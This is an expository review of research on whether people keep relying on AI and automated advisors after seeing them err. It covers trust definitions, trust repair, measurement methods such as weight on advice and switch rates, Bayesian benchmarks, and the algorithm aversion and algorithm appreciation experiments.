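# Measuring whether people keep relying on AI advisors after visible errors

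## What happens when an advisor is seen to be wrong

A driver has used the same navigation app for months. One evening it routes her onto a bridge that closed a week ago, and she has to turn round at the barrier. A minute later the app tells her to take the second exit at the roundabout, and she has to decide whether to follow it. One bad route among several hundred good ones is weak evidence against the app. But the error may also mean that the map is out of date for the whole district, in which case she should trust the next instruction less than usual.

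Psychologists and engineers study how people respond when they see an automated advisor make a mistake. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review, says this research began in earnest in the 1980s. It has covered factory controllers, autopilots, robots and, more recently, chatbots. Here, "advisor" means any such system, whether it gives a person advice or acts on their behalf. In a typical experiment, participants work with an advisor, see it make a mistake, and then either keep using it or stop. Results vary considerably between experiments, partly because researchers mean different things by "trust".

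### Trust and reliance

Much of the later work borrows its definition of trust from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that combined research on trust between people with research on machines. They define trust, roughly, as a person's attitude that an advisor will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Both conditions are necessary, so a driver who knows the way, or who doesn't mind a detour, has no need to trust her navigation app. Experimenters therefore have to give participants something to lose, though it can be very small. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), people played a guessing game with a humanoid robot and stood to lose a chocolate if they guessed wrong.

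Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice, leaving the system in charge, or not checking it. Lee and See put trust and reliance at different points in a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the driver believes the map is current, feels confident in the app, intends to follow it, and takes the exit.

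Trust does not always determine whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Operators with little trust in a system and a lot of confidence in themselves tend to take manual control, while those with little self-confidence tend to use the automation. So our driver may think poorly of the app after the bridge but still follow it because she is lost.

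Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, include the willingness to act on an agent's recommendations in their definition of trust. Lee and See object to such definitions because, if trust already includes the intention to act, researchers can't separate its effect from that of workload or self-confidence. If trust and reliance are distinct, as Lee and See argue, a fall in trust ratings after an error doesn't establish that people stopped following the advisor.

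Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an advisor and how reliable the advisor is. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Overtrust risks overreliance, which means following wrong advice when one's own judgment or a check would have done better. People who trust an advisor too little go without help that would have been useful.

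By this standard, a drop in reliance after an error may be right. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the system works as well as before, from chronic ones, such as a persistent software bug. Trust tends to fall and then recover after an acute failure, but with a chronic one it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The driver at the barrier cannot yet tell which kind she has met, but she can limit her doubts to the part that failed. People do seem capable of this. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

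### Violation and repair

A trust violation is an event, here usually an error, that gives the user reason to trust the advisor less. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Esterwood and Robert sort violations by which expectation the robot fails to meet. Violations of ability include unintended mistakes, and violations of integrity include acting against a teammate after promising not to. Violations of benevolence involve apparent ill will, and none of the studies they reviewed had examined one. Most visible errors are violations of ability.

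Trust can also fall sharply when the machine has made no mistake. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that, halfway through, declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone out of the player's sight. Half received only the message "I'm busy", while the other half were told that the robot had to help someone out of the building first. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. The robot returned after 30 seconds and then worked normally. By the end, players without the explanation had regained about half of their lost trust, reaching 6.21, and those with it had regained nearly all, reaching 7.89. These are ratings from 19 people per group, and the game required players to call the robot for certain fires, so it remains unclear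 whether they would otherwise have stopped using it.

Trust repair here means the recovery of trust after a violation, whether through a message from the system or simply through renewed good performance. This definition covers the partial recovery among players who heard no explanation, and it is more useful for comparing experiments than the narrower one in Pak and Rovira (2023), *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, which includes only what the system does in response to a violation to raise trust again. Esterwood and Robert list the usual strategies of this kind as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, which deals with online health advice, argues that trust is harder to recover than to build. People start out assuming that an advisor is trustworthy until proven otherwise. After a violation,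 they no longer assume this, and the advisor must also overcome their bad feeling.

### The usual order of an experiment

The study by Kox and colleagues illustrates the standard sequence. Participants watched first-person videos of a search through an abandoned building while a small drone scouted ahead and reported on each floor whether it had detected danger. Its warning on the first floor was correct, and participants then rated their trust in it. Halfway through the search the drone gave wrong advice, and they rated their trust again. Half of them then heard the drone apologise and explain its error, while the rest heard nothing, before all gave a final rating. Trust recovered more after the apology among the 64 civilians, but the researchers did not find that effect among the 65 military participants.

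The reliable phase comes first because trust has to exist before it can be violated. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* makes this assumption explicit, and its robot tried to build trust before doing anything to damage it. According to Lee and See, trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines than when it starts low and improves, so two experiments with the same number of errors in a different order can produce different results.

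The drone study did not test reliance, because its participants watched someone else walk through the house and never had to decide whether to believe the drone. A fuller design would end with a decision in which the advisor's recommendation can change what the person does. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) comes closer to this. It followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice, varying whether the advice was accurate and whether an explanation followed the error. Participants reported how far they intended to rely on the advisor, but the study did not measure whether they actually did.

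The timing of trust measurements affects what a study can show. Pak and Rovira point out that most repair studies compare several messages by measuring trust only after the repair. These studies can rank an apology against a denial, but they can't show whether trust returned to its earlier level because they didn't record that level. The time between error, repair and measurement also differs from study to study.

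Lee and See's account of how trust changes over time explains why the gap between a fault and the measurement of trust matters. In the work they review, the effect of a fault is largest at first and then fades roughly exponentially. In an idealised case, if a brief fault lowers trust by *D*, the shortfall after time *t* is *D*·e^(−*t*/*τ*), where the time constant *τ* expresses how slowly trust follows performance. If *τ* were five minutes, a value chosen only for illustration, a questionnaire one minute after the fault would pick up 82 percent of the original drop, and one after fifteen minutes only 5 percent. Two researchers who ran the same experiment but gave the questionnaire at these different times could therefore disagree about whether the error mattered. A model of this type accounted for between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

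Researchers also have to check whether the error lowered trust at all. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, people worked with an industrial robot that gave predictive cues with eyes or arrows. Their trust rose during error-free work, fell after a wrong cue and then recovered, which is the standard sequence. A related experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, found the reverse with about forty participants. Trust fell after the error-free block and rose after the block with failures. Without a rating before the error, the second result would have looked like ordinary high trust.

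### How an error becomes visible

People can recognise some errors as they happen, without an expert pointing them out. In a driving-simulator study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, the automated car swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Errors like this are also immediately dangerous.

Some errors are visible only to users who know enough to spot them. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. They attribute this to self-confidence, but drivers who know the streets can also recognise a poor route. When an experimenter plants the same error for everyone, some participants may therefore not notice it, and experts and novices may react differently partly because they differ in what they notice.

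In the remaining cases, someone has to reveal the right answer, which researchers call outcome feedback. It is the easiest of the three routes for an experimenter to control. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave participants outcome feedback in one experiment and withheld it in another. Only participants who received it came to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one. Outside the laboratory, people may learn the right answer late or never. For example, it can take years to find out that an investment recommendation was bad.

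Users who stop relying on a system after an error can also lose the chance to see how it performs. People can still observe an alerting system that marks possible targets on a screen while ignoring its advice, but an operator who switches an automatic pump controller to manual can no longer watch the automation work. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust may not fully recover after a system improves. An experiment that keeps presenting advice after the error gives participants a chance to notice an improvement that someone who had deleted the app would miss.

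### Four research traditions

The experiments come from fields that study different machines and measure people's responses in different ways. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people operate equipment such as aircraft and control rooms, combine trust questionnaires with measures of behaviour, such as monitoring and manual takeover, and sometimes with physiological signals. In advice-taking research, a participant called the "judge" usually answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and answers again, and researchers measure how far the judge's answer moves. Human-robot interaction researchers mostly collect trust ratings or observe whether people comply with the robot; 19 of the 22 repair studies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed used at least one of these measures. Researchers studying language models typically compare a person's answer or opinion before and after a conversation.

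These measures are not interchangeable. A driver who glances at the road more often is relying less on the automation, even if she never touches the wheel and her questionnaire answers show no change in trust. A participant who copies a chatbot's answer to a physics puzzle may have no particular attitude toward the chatbot. When studies from two traditions report different reactions to error, the first thing to check is whether they measured the same kind of reaction.

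### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that people abandon a machine too quickly. The best-known form of this is algorithm aversion, in which people choose a human's judgment over a more accurate algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Han and Ko attribute this to what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so take a single error as proof that it is fundamentally inadequate. They attribute a person's error to circumstances instead. Lee and See's examples of needless rejection include paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefits.

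The opposite expectation is that people keep following a machine when they should not. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

These cases are weaker evidence about how people respond to visible errors than they appear. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew had not recognised the error they failed to correct, and the mill operators' refusal may not have followed an error. Experiments on monitoring also suggest that a good part of overreliance may come from people not watching the automation. People who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost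 all of them. Experienced pilots did no better when faults were infrequent and they had other tasks.

When someone sees the mistake and still follows the next piece of advice, the explanation must be different. The person may be acting sensibly. Lee and See note that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and an advisor that sometimes errs can still perform better than its user. Alternatively, the person may doubt their own judgment or lack the time to form one.

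Both expectations can also hold within a single experiment. Lee and See describe a loop in which people who use a system see it work and trust it more, while people who avoid it learn nothing new and keep avoiding it. Small differences in initial trust can lead one operator to fully automatic control and another to fully manual control. If an error causes the same divergence, the group average will show a moderate decline in reliance that hardly any participant showed.

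## How reliance after an error is measured

After a navigation app directs a driver to a closed bridge, the driver might think less of the app, compare its next route with a paper map, ignore one of its turns, or delete it. Researchers need a different measure for each reaction. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists about thirty measures that researchers have used, covering what people report, what they do, and bodily signals such as eye movements and heart rate.

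### Questionnaires and ratings

The most cited questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. Its twelve items cover both trust (whether the system is reliable, for example) and distrust (whether it is deceptive). Because it takes a while to fill in, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the session, when the effect of a single error may have faded. Later studies found it less sensitive than other scales, so it could also miss a small loss of trust.

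Even more researchers write their own question, typically a single item on how much the participant trusts the system. It takes seconds to answer, so they can repeat it throughout the task and track how trust falls and recovers. In the quickest version, participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last time, which gives the direction of each change but not its size. But each question interrupts the task, and asking often can change what the questions are meant to measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a study by Monfort and colleagues (2018), who found that repeatedly giving people a six-item workload questionnaire raised their workload by 18 percent.

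Because reliance also depends on self-confidence, Lee and Moray in 1994 asked participants to rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves. They expected operators to rely on the automation when trust exceeded self-confidence. By this rule, someone whose trust falls from 8 to 6 out of 10 after an error, but whose self-confidence is only 4, would keep relying on it.

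### Choosing, taking over and checking

Behavioural measures record a decision, usually without interrupting the task. The simplest asks participants, after they have seen the error, whether their own answers, another person's or the machine's should count in the next round. This choice is all or nothing, so a participant who strongly preferred the machine may lose much of their trust and still pick it, while one who barely preferred it may drop it after a trivial mistake. The result also depends on the alternatives, since people who would choose an experienced colleague over the machine might keep the machine if they otherwise had to guess.

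Some researchers measure trust by how much money participants send to an automated teammate in an investment game. Participants can send any part of the money they are given, knowing that the amount sent may triple. The game often takes place after participants have worked with the system for a while, so it reflects the trust they have built up by then and can't show how they treated the first recommendation after an error.

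For systems that act by themselves, such as autopilots, researchers can record when the user takes back control. Lee and Moray suggested that operators lean towards manual control but dislike switching modes, so a takeover means that their distrust has become strong enough to overcome that dislike. This measure misses smaller losses of trust. An operator may also leave a system she distrusts in control because she is too busy to take over.

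Checking can reveal doubts that aren't strong enough to make someone take over. Researchers count how often participants verify a recommendation, or use eye tracking to record how often they look at the part of the screen where the automation is working. Some add a penalty for checking, such as the 30 seconds Pak and colleagues used in 2012, because checking usually takes time or effort in real work. But people also check more when they have little else to do, and someone who checks every recommendation may still accept them all. How often these checks catch rare errors is a separate question, which matters most for human oversight.

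Response times are harder to interpret because researchers have read slowness in opposite ways. When someone is slow to decide whether to accept advice, they have taken it as a sign of distrust, reasoning that the person is weighing the advice. They have taken a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, reasoning that the person had stopped paying attention, though the evidence for this is mixed. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* advises against using heart rate or skin conductance as a main measure, since both have had limited success in practice.

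Researchers often calculate how frequently participants follow the advice in each block of trials, but this rate can hide a brief reaction to an error. A participant who follows the advice in four of five trials has a rate of 80 percent, whether the one refusal came immediately after the error or three trials later. To detect a brief loss of reliance, researchers have to analyse the trials one by one from the error onwards.

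### Answers before and after advice

Most studies of AI advice now use a procedure from advice-taking research in which people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer matters because people can agree with advice without relying on it. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and a program then suggests pneumonia, the program may or may not have influenced her final diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes such cases when measuring reliance. The switch rate is calculated from the disagreement trials, where the person's first answer differs from the advisor's, and is the share of these in which the person adopts the advisor's answer.

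Measured reliance can depend on whether all trials are counted or only those where the advice contradicts a person's earlier answer. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau (2025), reported in *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as real and AI-generated photographs. They did this first on their own and again, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Their answers matched the advice in 77 percent of all trials. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, they gave the advised answer 61 percent of the time.

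Even the lower figure probably overstates the influence of the advice, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. With two categories, someone who guesses both times will reverse her answer half the time without any advice. Collecting both answers in a single trial should reduce this problem, but it makes participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, which chatbot users don't have to do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, see an advantage in having people make their own prediction first, since they then can't simply rely on the AI. But the same procedure may make reliance look lower than it is in everyday use.

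For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant estimates that a jar holds 100 sweets, receives the advice 140 and revises the estimate to 120. The participant moved 20 of the 40 sweets towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 20/40, or 0.5. If the participant then sees the advisor make an error and, given the same advice on a similar jar, moves only from 100 to 110, the weight falls to 10/40, or 0.25. Unlike a switch rate, this measure detects partial reliance.

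The weight of advice can take extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. A participant who starts at 138, receives the advice 140 and ends at 143 has a weight of 2.5, and a few trials like this can distort an average. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero. A mean of 0.25 could also come from a quarter of the people adopting the advice completely while the rest ignore it.

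### A comparison group that saw no error

People may change how much they rely on an advisor for reasons unrelated to its errors. They might get tired, or learn the task and begin to trust their own judgment more. To separate these changes from the effect of an error, researchers need a control group that does the same task without seeing the advisor make an error.

Suppose the switch rate falls from 80 to 55 percent among participants who see the error, and from 80 to 75 percent in the control group. The effect of the error is the difference between the two changes:

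(55 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −20 percentage points

Without the control group, a researcher would have attributed the whole 25-point drop to the error. A researcher without a control group could also miss an effect. If reliance in the control group rose from 80 to 90 percent as people got used to the advisor, while the error group stayed at 80 percent, the error would have reduced reliance by 10 points.

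Comparing the change in reliance between people who saw an error and people who didn't assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the error. Random assignment makes that plausible, but the later trials must also match. If the error group happened to get harder questions afterwards, participants might rely on the advisor more, which would hide a loss of trust. When researchers reveal an error by giving the right answer, they should also give the control group the right answer on a trial where the advisor was correct. Otherwise they can't tell the effect of the error from the effect of receiving feedback.

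Peters and Scharlau had no comparison group whose advice kept the same accuracy throughout. For all participants, the advice was correct about 90 percent of the time in the first 72 trials, dropped to 75, 60 and then 45 percent over three blocks of 24 trials, and returned to 90 percent for the last 72. The two groups differed only in their instructions, which urged one group to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This warning did not improve performance. Because everyone went through the decline, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the errors on trust from the effect of having worked through more than a hundred trials.

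### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

A lower switch rate is an improvement only if people have stopped following bad advice rather than good advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two rates to separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people follow correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100 percent on both.

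An invented example shows why both are necessary. Two participants behave identically before an error, and their switch rates fall by the same amount afterwards. In each period they have 50 disagreement trials, and the advisor is right in 40.

| | Both, before the error | Participant A, after | Participant B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Followed wrong advice | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
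| Switch rate | 78% | 48% | 48% |
| Correct final answers | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Participant A has become more suspicious of all the advisor's recommendations and gets nine more answers wrong. Participant B has learned to recognise the bad advice, and B's overall score barely drops, although B now also rejects some helpful advice.

In a task with two categories, either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can be calculated directly from how often people switch to the AI's answer. Peters and Scharlau's participants adopted the advised answer in about 74 percent of disagreements when the advice was right and about 35 percent when it was wrong. Their relative AI reliance was therefore about 74 percent and their relative self-reliance about 65 percent. They distinguished good advice from bad to some extent,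 though part of the difference may come from people correcting their own earlier slips without the AI's help.

An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, is based only on whether the final decision was right. It counts a person as overreliant if she gives the same wrong final answer as the advisor, even if she had chosen that answer before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that there is an ethical difference between a doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice and one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

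Calculating the two rates requires a lot of data, which is a serious difficulty for studies of errors. Suppose an advisor is right 90 percent of the time, its user is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 50 trials, the user will be wrong and the advisor right about 13 or 14 times, but the reverse will happen only three or four times. A researcher interested in the first few trials after an error would have almost no data for calculating one person's self-reliance. Recruiting many participants helps. Planting more errors would also provide more data, but each would give participants a new reason to distrust the advisor. This may be one reason why, as Raees and Papangelis note, researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time.

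### How much one error should matter

A statistically clear drop in reliance can still be an appropriate response to an error. To judge whether people overreact, researchers need a benchmark for how far an error should lower a person's estimate of the advisor, and a simple Bayesian model provides one. Suppose the driver's opinion of her app is equivalent to having seen *a* good routes and *b* bad ones. She expects the app to be right with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each further good route adds one to *a*, and each bad one adds one to *b*. Statisticians describe such a belief as a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution.

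If she expects 90 percent accuracy and that belief carries as much weight as ten observed routes, it is Beta(9, 1). One error lowers her estimate to 9/11, or 82 percent, and four errors in a row lower it to 9/14, or 64 percent. If she installed the app yesterday on a friend's recommendation, she might still expect 90 percent accuracy, but with the weight of only two routes, or Beta(1.8, 0.2). One error then lowers her estimate to 1.8/3, or 60 percent, and four lower it to 1.8/6, or 30 percent. With the weight of a hundred routes, one error would lower it only to 89 percent.

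Whether she should stop using the app depends on what she would do without it. Suppose she would pick the right route 70 percent of the time by herself. She should then keep the app after one error and drop it after four if her belief is worth ten routes, but drop it after one if her belief is worth only two. A driver who would be right 85 percent of the time has reason to drop it after one error even with the stronger belief, and so does anyone who has a better app. Quitting after one mistake can therefore be rational. To call it algorithm aversion, a researcher has to know what the participant believed beforehand, how accurate she is alone and what alternative she had.

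The model also predicts slow recovery. At an expected accuracy of 90 percent, an error moves the estimate nine times as far as a correct answer, so it takes nine correct answers in a row after one error to bring the estimate back to 90 percent, however strong the original belief was. Peters and Scharlau mention the common finding that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. With a highly accurate advisor, some of that asymmetry is rational, and an experiment that ends three trials after the error is too short for a full recovery.

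A similar benchmark exists for numerical estimates. If the person's errors and the advisor's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), where *s* and *a* are the standard deviations of the person's errors and the advisor's. When the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. A fall to 0.25, as in the example of the sweets, would be right if the participant now thought the advisor's errors were typically about 1.7 times as large as her own. Guo and colleagues recommend a comparison of this general type, between people's results and the best possible combination of the human's and the AI's predictions.

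The Beta model treats errors as random draws from an advisor whose accuracy never changes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when errors are random and nobody can detect them, people do best by always following whichever is more accurate on average, the advisor or themselves. When errors are systematic, people can do better by judging case by case, as the driver would if she doubted the app only near the bridge. An absurd mistake may also justify a larger drop than the model allows, because it suggests a fault that a near miss would not.

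### When ratings and behaviour diverge

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed research on how people adjust their trust in AI advisors when something is at risk or sources conflict. They conclude that after a failure, reliance often falls less than reported trust. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the six studies they reviewed measured attitudes or intentions to use a system, and only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment (Klingbeil et al., 2024), reliance fell less than trust ratings, and people kept following bad advice. However, experiments with language models have also found gaps between ratings and behaviour.

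In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants' ability to tell the two categories apart fell during a run of bad advice and then returned to its earlier level, well above what they had achieved alone. This is only indirect evidence of reliance, because better advice improves the score of anyone who follows it at all. Participants also reported going back to using the advice as much as before. Their trust ratings, however, had dropped by the end of the worst block and did not recover, according to the paper's results and discussion, although its abstract gives the opposite direction. Across participants, average trust and switch rate correlated at 0.43, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in switching unexplained.

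Reported trust and reliance should diverge somewhat even when people respond sensibly to an error. A user who is right 70 percent of the time, and whose estimate of the advisor's accuracy falls from 90 to 82 percent, should report less trust but follow the advice just as often. The two measures also have no common unit, so it isn't obvious whether a drop of one point on a seven-point trust scale is larger than a drop of ten points in the switch rate. A finding that trust fell more than reliance therefore doesn't establish overreliance. To establish it, researchers also need to know how accurate the advisor and the user were after the error, and few of the studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed measured behaviour after the error.

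## Forecasting: choosing between a person and a model after seeing both err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, measured what people do after an advisor errs. In its five studies, people bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's, after some of them had watched the model err, and their pay depended on their choice. The model forecast better than the humans in every study, so betting on the human earned people less on average.

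### A bet on ten students

In the first study, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played an MBA admissions officer. They had to predict how successful a real student had turned out to be, using details from the student's application such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. Participants gave their prediction as a percentile among the student's classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a model to make the same prediction from the same information.

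Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. The control group of 91 saw no forecasts. The other three groups, of 90 people each, practiced on 15 students and learned the true percentile after each one. In the "model" condition, they saw the model's prediction alongside the true percentile. In the "human" condition, they made their own prediction and saw how far off it was. In the "model-and-human" condition, they made their own prediction and also saw the model's, then compared both with the true percentile. Participants earned nothing for these practice forecasts.

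The next round covered ten more students, and participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before it started, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

The other studies varied this design. Study 2 put all participants in the model-and-human condition and compared three payment rules. In Studies 3a and 3b, people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers and bet on a single forecast worth up to $1. In Study 4, each participant chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

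| Study | Forecast | Participants | Model's average error | Humans' average error | Drop in share betting on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA success (percentile) | 361 | 23.1 | 26.7 | about 40 points |
| 2 | MBA success (percentile) | 206 | 22.6 | 29.1 | no comparison group |
| 3a | Airline passengers (rank) | 410 | 4.3 | 8.5 | about 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers (rank) | 1,036 | 4.4 | 8.3 | about 15 points |
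| 4 | MBA success (percentile) | 354 | 23.1 | 26.7 | about 23 points |

The last column compares people who saw both the model and the human perform with people who had not seen the model perform. Its figures are estimates worked back from the paper's chi-squared tests, using

drop ≈ √(χ² · *p*(1 − *p*) · (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups and *p* is the share of both groups together who bet on the model. The exact value of *p* makes little difference as long as it lies between about 30 and 70 percent. In Study 1, χ² was 39.94 with groups of 181 and 90, which gives a drop of 37 to 41 points.

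Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model win, yet even they bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat of 3a because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the effect appeared again.

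### Losing confidence in the model

On a five-point scale, confidence in the model's forecasts averaged 3.04 in the control group of Study 1 and 2.49 among people who had watched the model make forecasts. Confidence in one's own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors, but this difference was not significant. The other studies showed a similar pattern, except that in Study 4, where the human errors were made by a stranger, confidence in the human also fell significantly.

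Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. But their participants never saw the two make the same mistake. The humans made larger errors and participants still lost less confidence in them, so the researchers infer that the same would be true if the errors were equal.

Another set of answers makes the asymmetry look smaller. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 right, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected to get 8.4 right. Both estimates were about half the control group's, so on this measure people learned about as much from their own errors as from the model's. The estimate for the model dropped by more states because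 it started higher. Even the lower estimates were too optimistic, since the true figures were 6.0 for the model and 2.2 for people.

So the loss of confidence was at least partly a correction, but the bets are harder to defend. In Study 1, people who had seen both forecasters estimated afterwards that the model's forecasts came within 5 percentiles 37 percent of the time and that their own did so 32 percent of the time. The bonus paid for forecasts that close, so they should have expected to earn more with the model. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. Even among those equally confident in the two, a majority chose the human.

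Choosing their own forecasts over the model's was more understandable for people in the model condition. They had seen the model make errors but had not learned that they would do worse, and they estimated its hit rate at 28 percent and their own at 33 percent. A driver is in a similar position if she has seen her navigation app fail but has never tried the district without it.

### What the bet can measure

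The bet was an all-or-nothing choice with little money at stake. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts, so the wrong choice cost about 40 cents. In the airline studies, it cost about 20 cents.

The errors were also mild, since participants saw them only as the distance between two numbers. Nearly every forecast missed by something, so people were reacting to a mediocre record over 10 or 15 trials rather than to an error after a period of reliable work. The MBA model did only slightly better than a constant guess. It was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, while someone who answered "50" every time would be off by 25 if the students were spread evenly across the percentiles.

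Study 2 shows that the bet also depends on self-confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues paid one group for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. This group bet on the model less often than the other participants did. They had about as much confidence in the model as everyone else but more in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). A researcher who looked only at the bets might have thought that the payment rule had turned people against the model.

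### When people prefer the algorithm

People can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were accurate, because the figure was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The difference was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the last of these results, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the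 human advice.

The two experiments offered people different comparisons, so this result need not contradict algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, and participants could keep as much of their own guess as they liked. Someone could give an algorithm more weight than strangers and still prefer her own judgment to both if forced to choose.

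Logg and colleagues tested this by giving 403 people the airline task without showing them any past performance, as in the earlier control condition. In one group, 88 percent chose the model over another participant's forecast, while in the other, 66 percent chose it over their own. Both groups were almost equally confident in the model, but people trusted their own forecast more than another participant's.

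The other difference is that nobody in these experiments saw the algorithm make an error, which is why Logg and colleagues regard their findings as consistent with the earlier ones. Participants in the Dietvorst studies also preferred the model or were indifferent before seeing any performance.

Of the two differences, seeing errors matters more to the change in preference. Study 4 also offered a choice between the model and a stranger, and watching both perform still reduced the share betting on the model by about 23 percentage points. But errors don't always reverse a preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people considering logic problems still preferred advice from a computerised "expert system" after seeing it err.

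### How large and how obvious the error is

The Dietvorst studies did not systematically vary the size of the model's errors. Later experiments from MIT, reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), varied it by telling participants how far off an AI or a human forecaster had been before asking which they preferred. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. When the errors were equal, participants did not abandon the AI. According to the paper, people can still support an AI that does worse than they expected, but they turn away from it when its error is larger than they would expect from a human.

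This explains much of the difference between the MBA and airline studies. In Study 1, the control group expected their own forecasts to be within 5 percentiles 37 percent of the time. The model was that accurate only about 18 percent of the time, judging by the bonuses it would have earned, so it looked worse than people expected to be themselves. The share betting on it fell by about 40 points. In Study 3b, the control group expected to be off by 8.1 ranks on average, and the model was off by only 4.4, so it should have looked good. The share betting on it fell much less, by about 15 points, but the MIT account does not predict any drop. The comparison is also loose, since the MBA participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory and the airline participants were online workers in their thirties on average.

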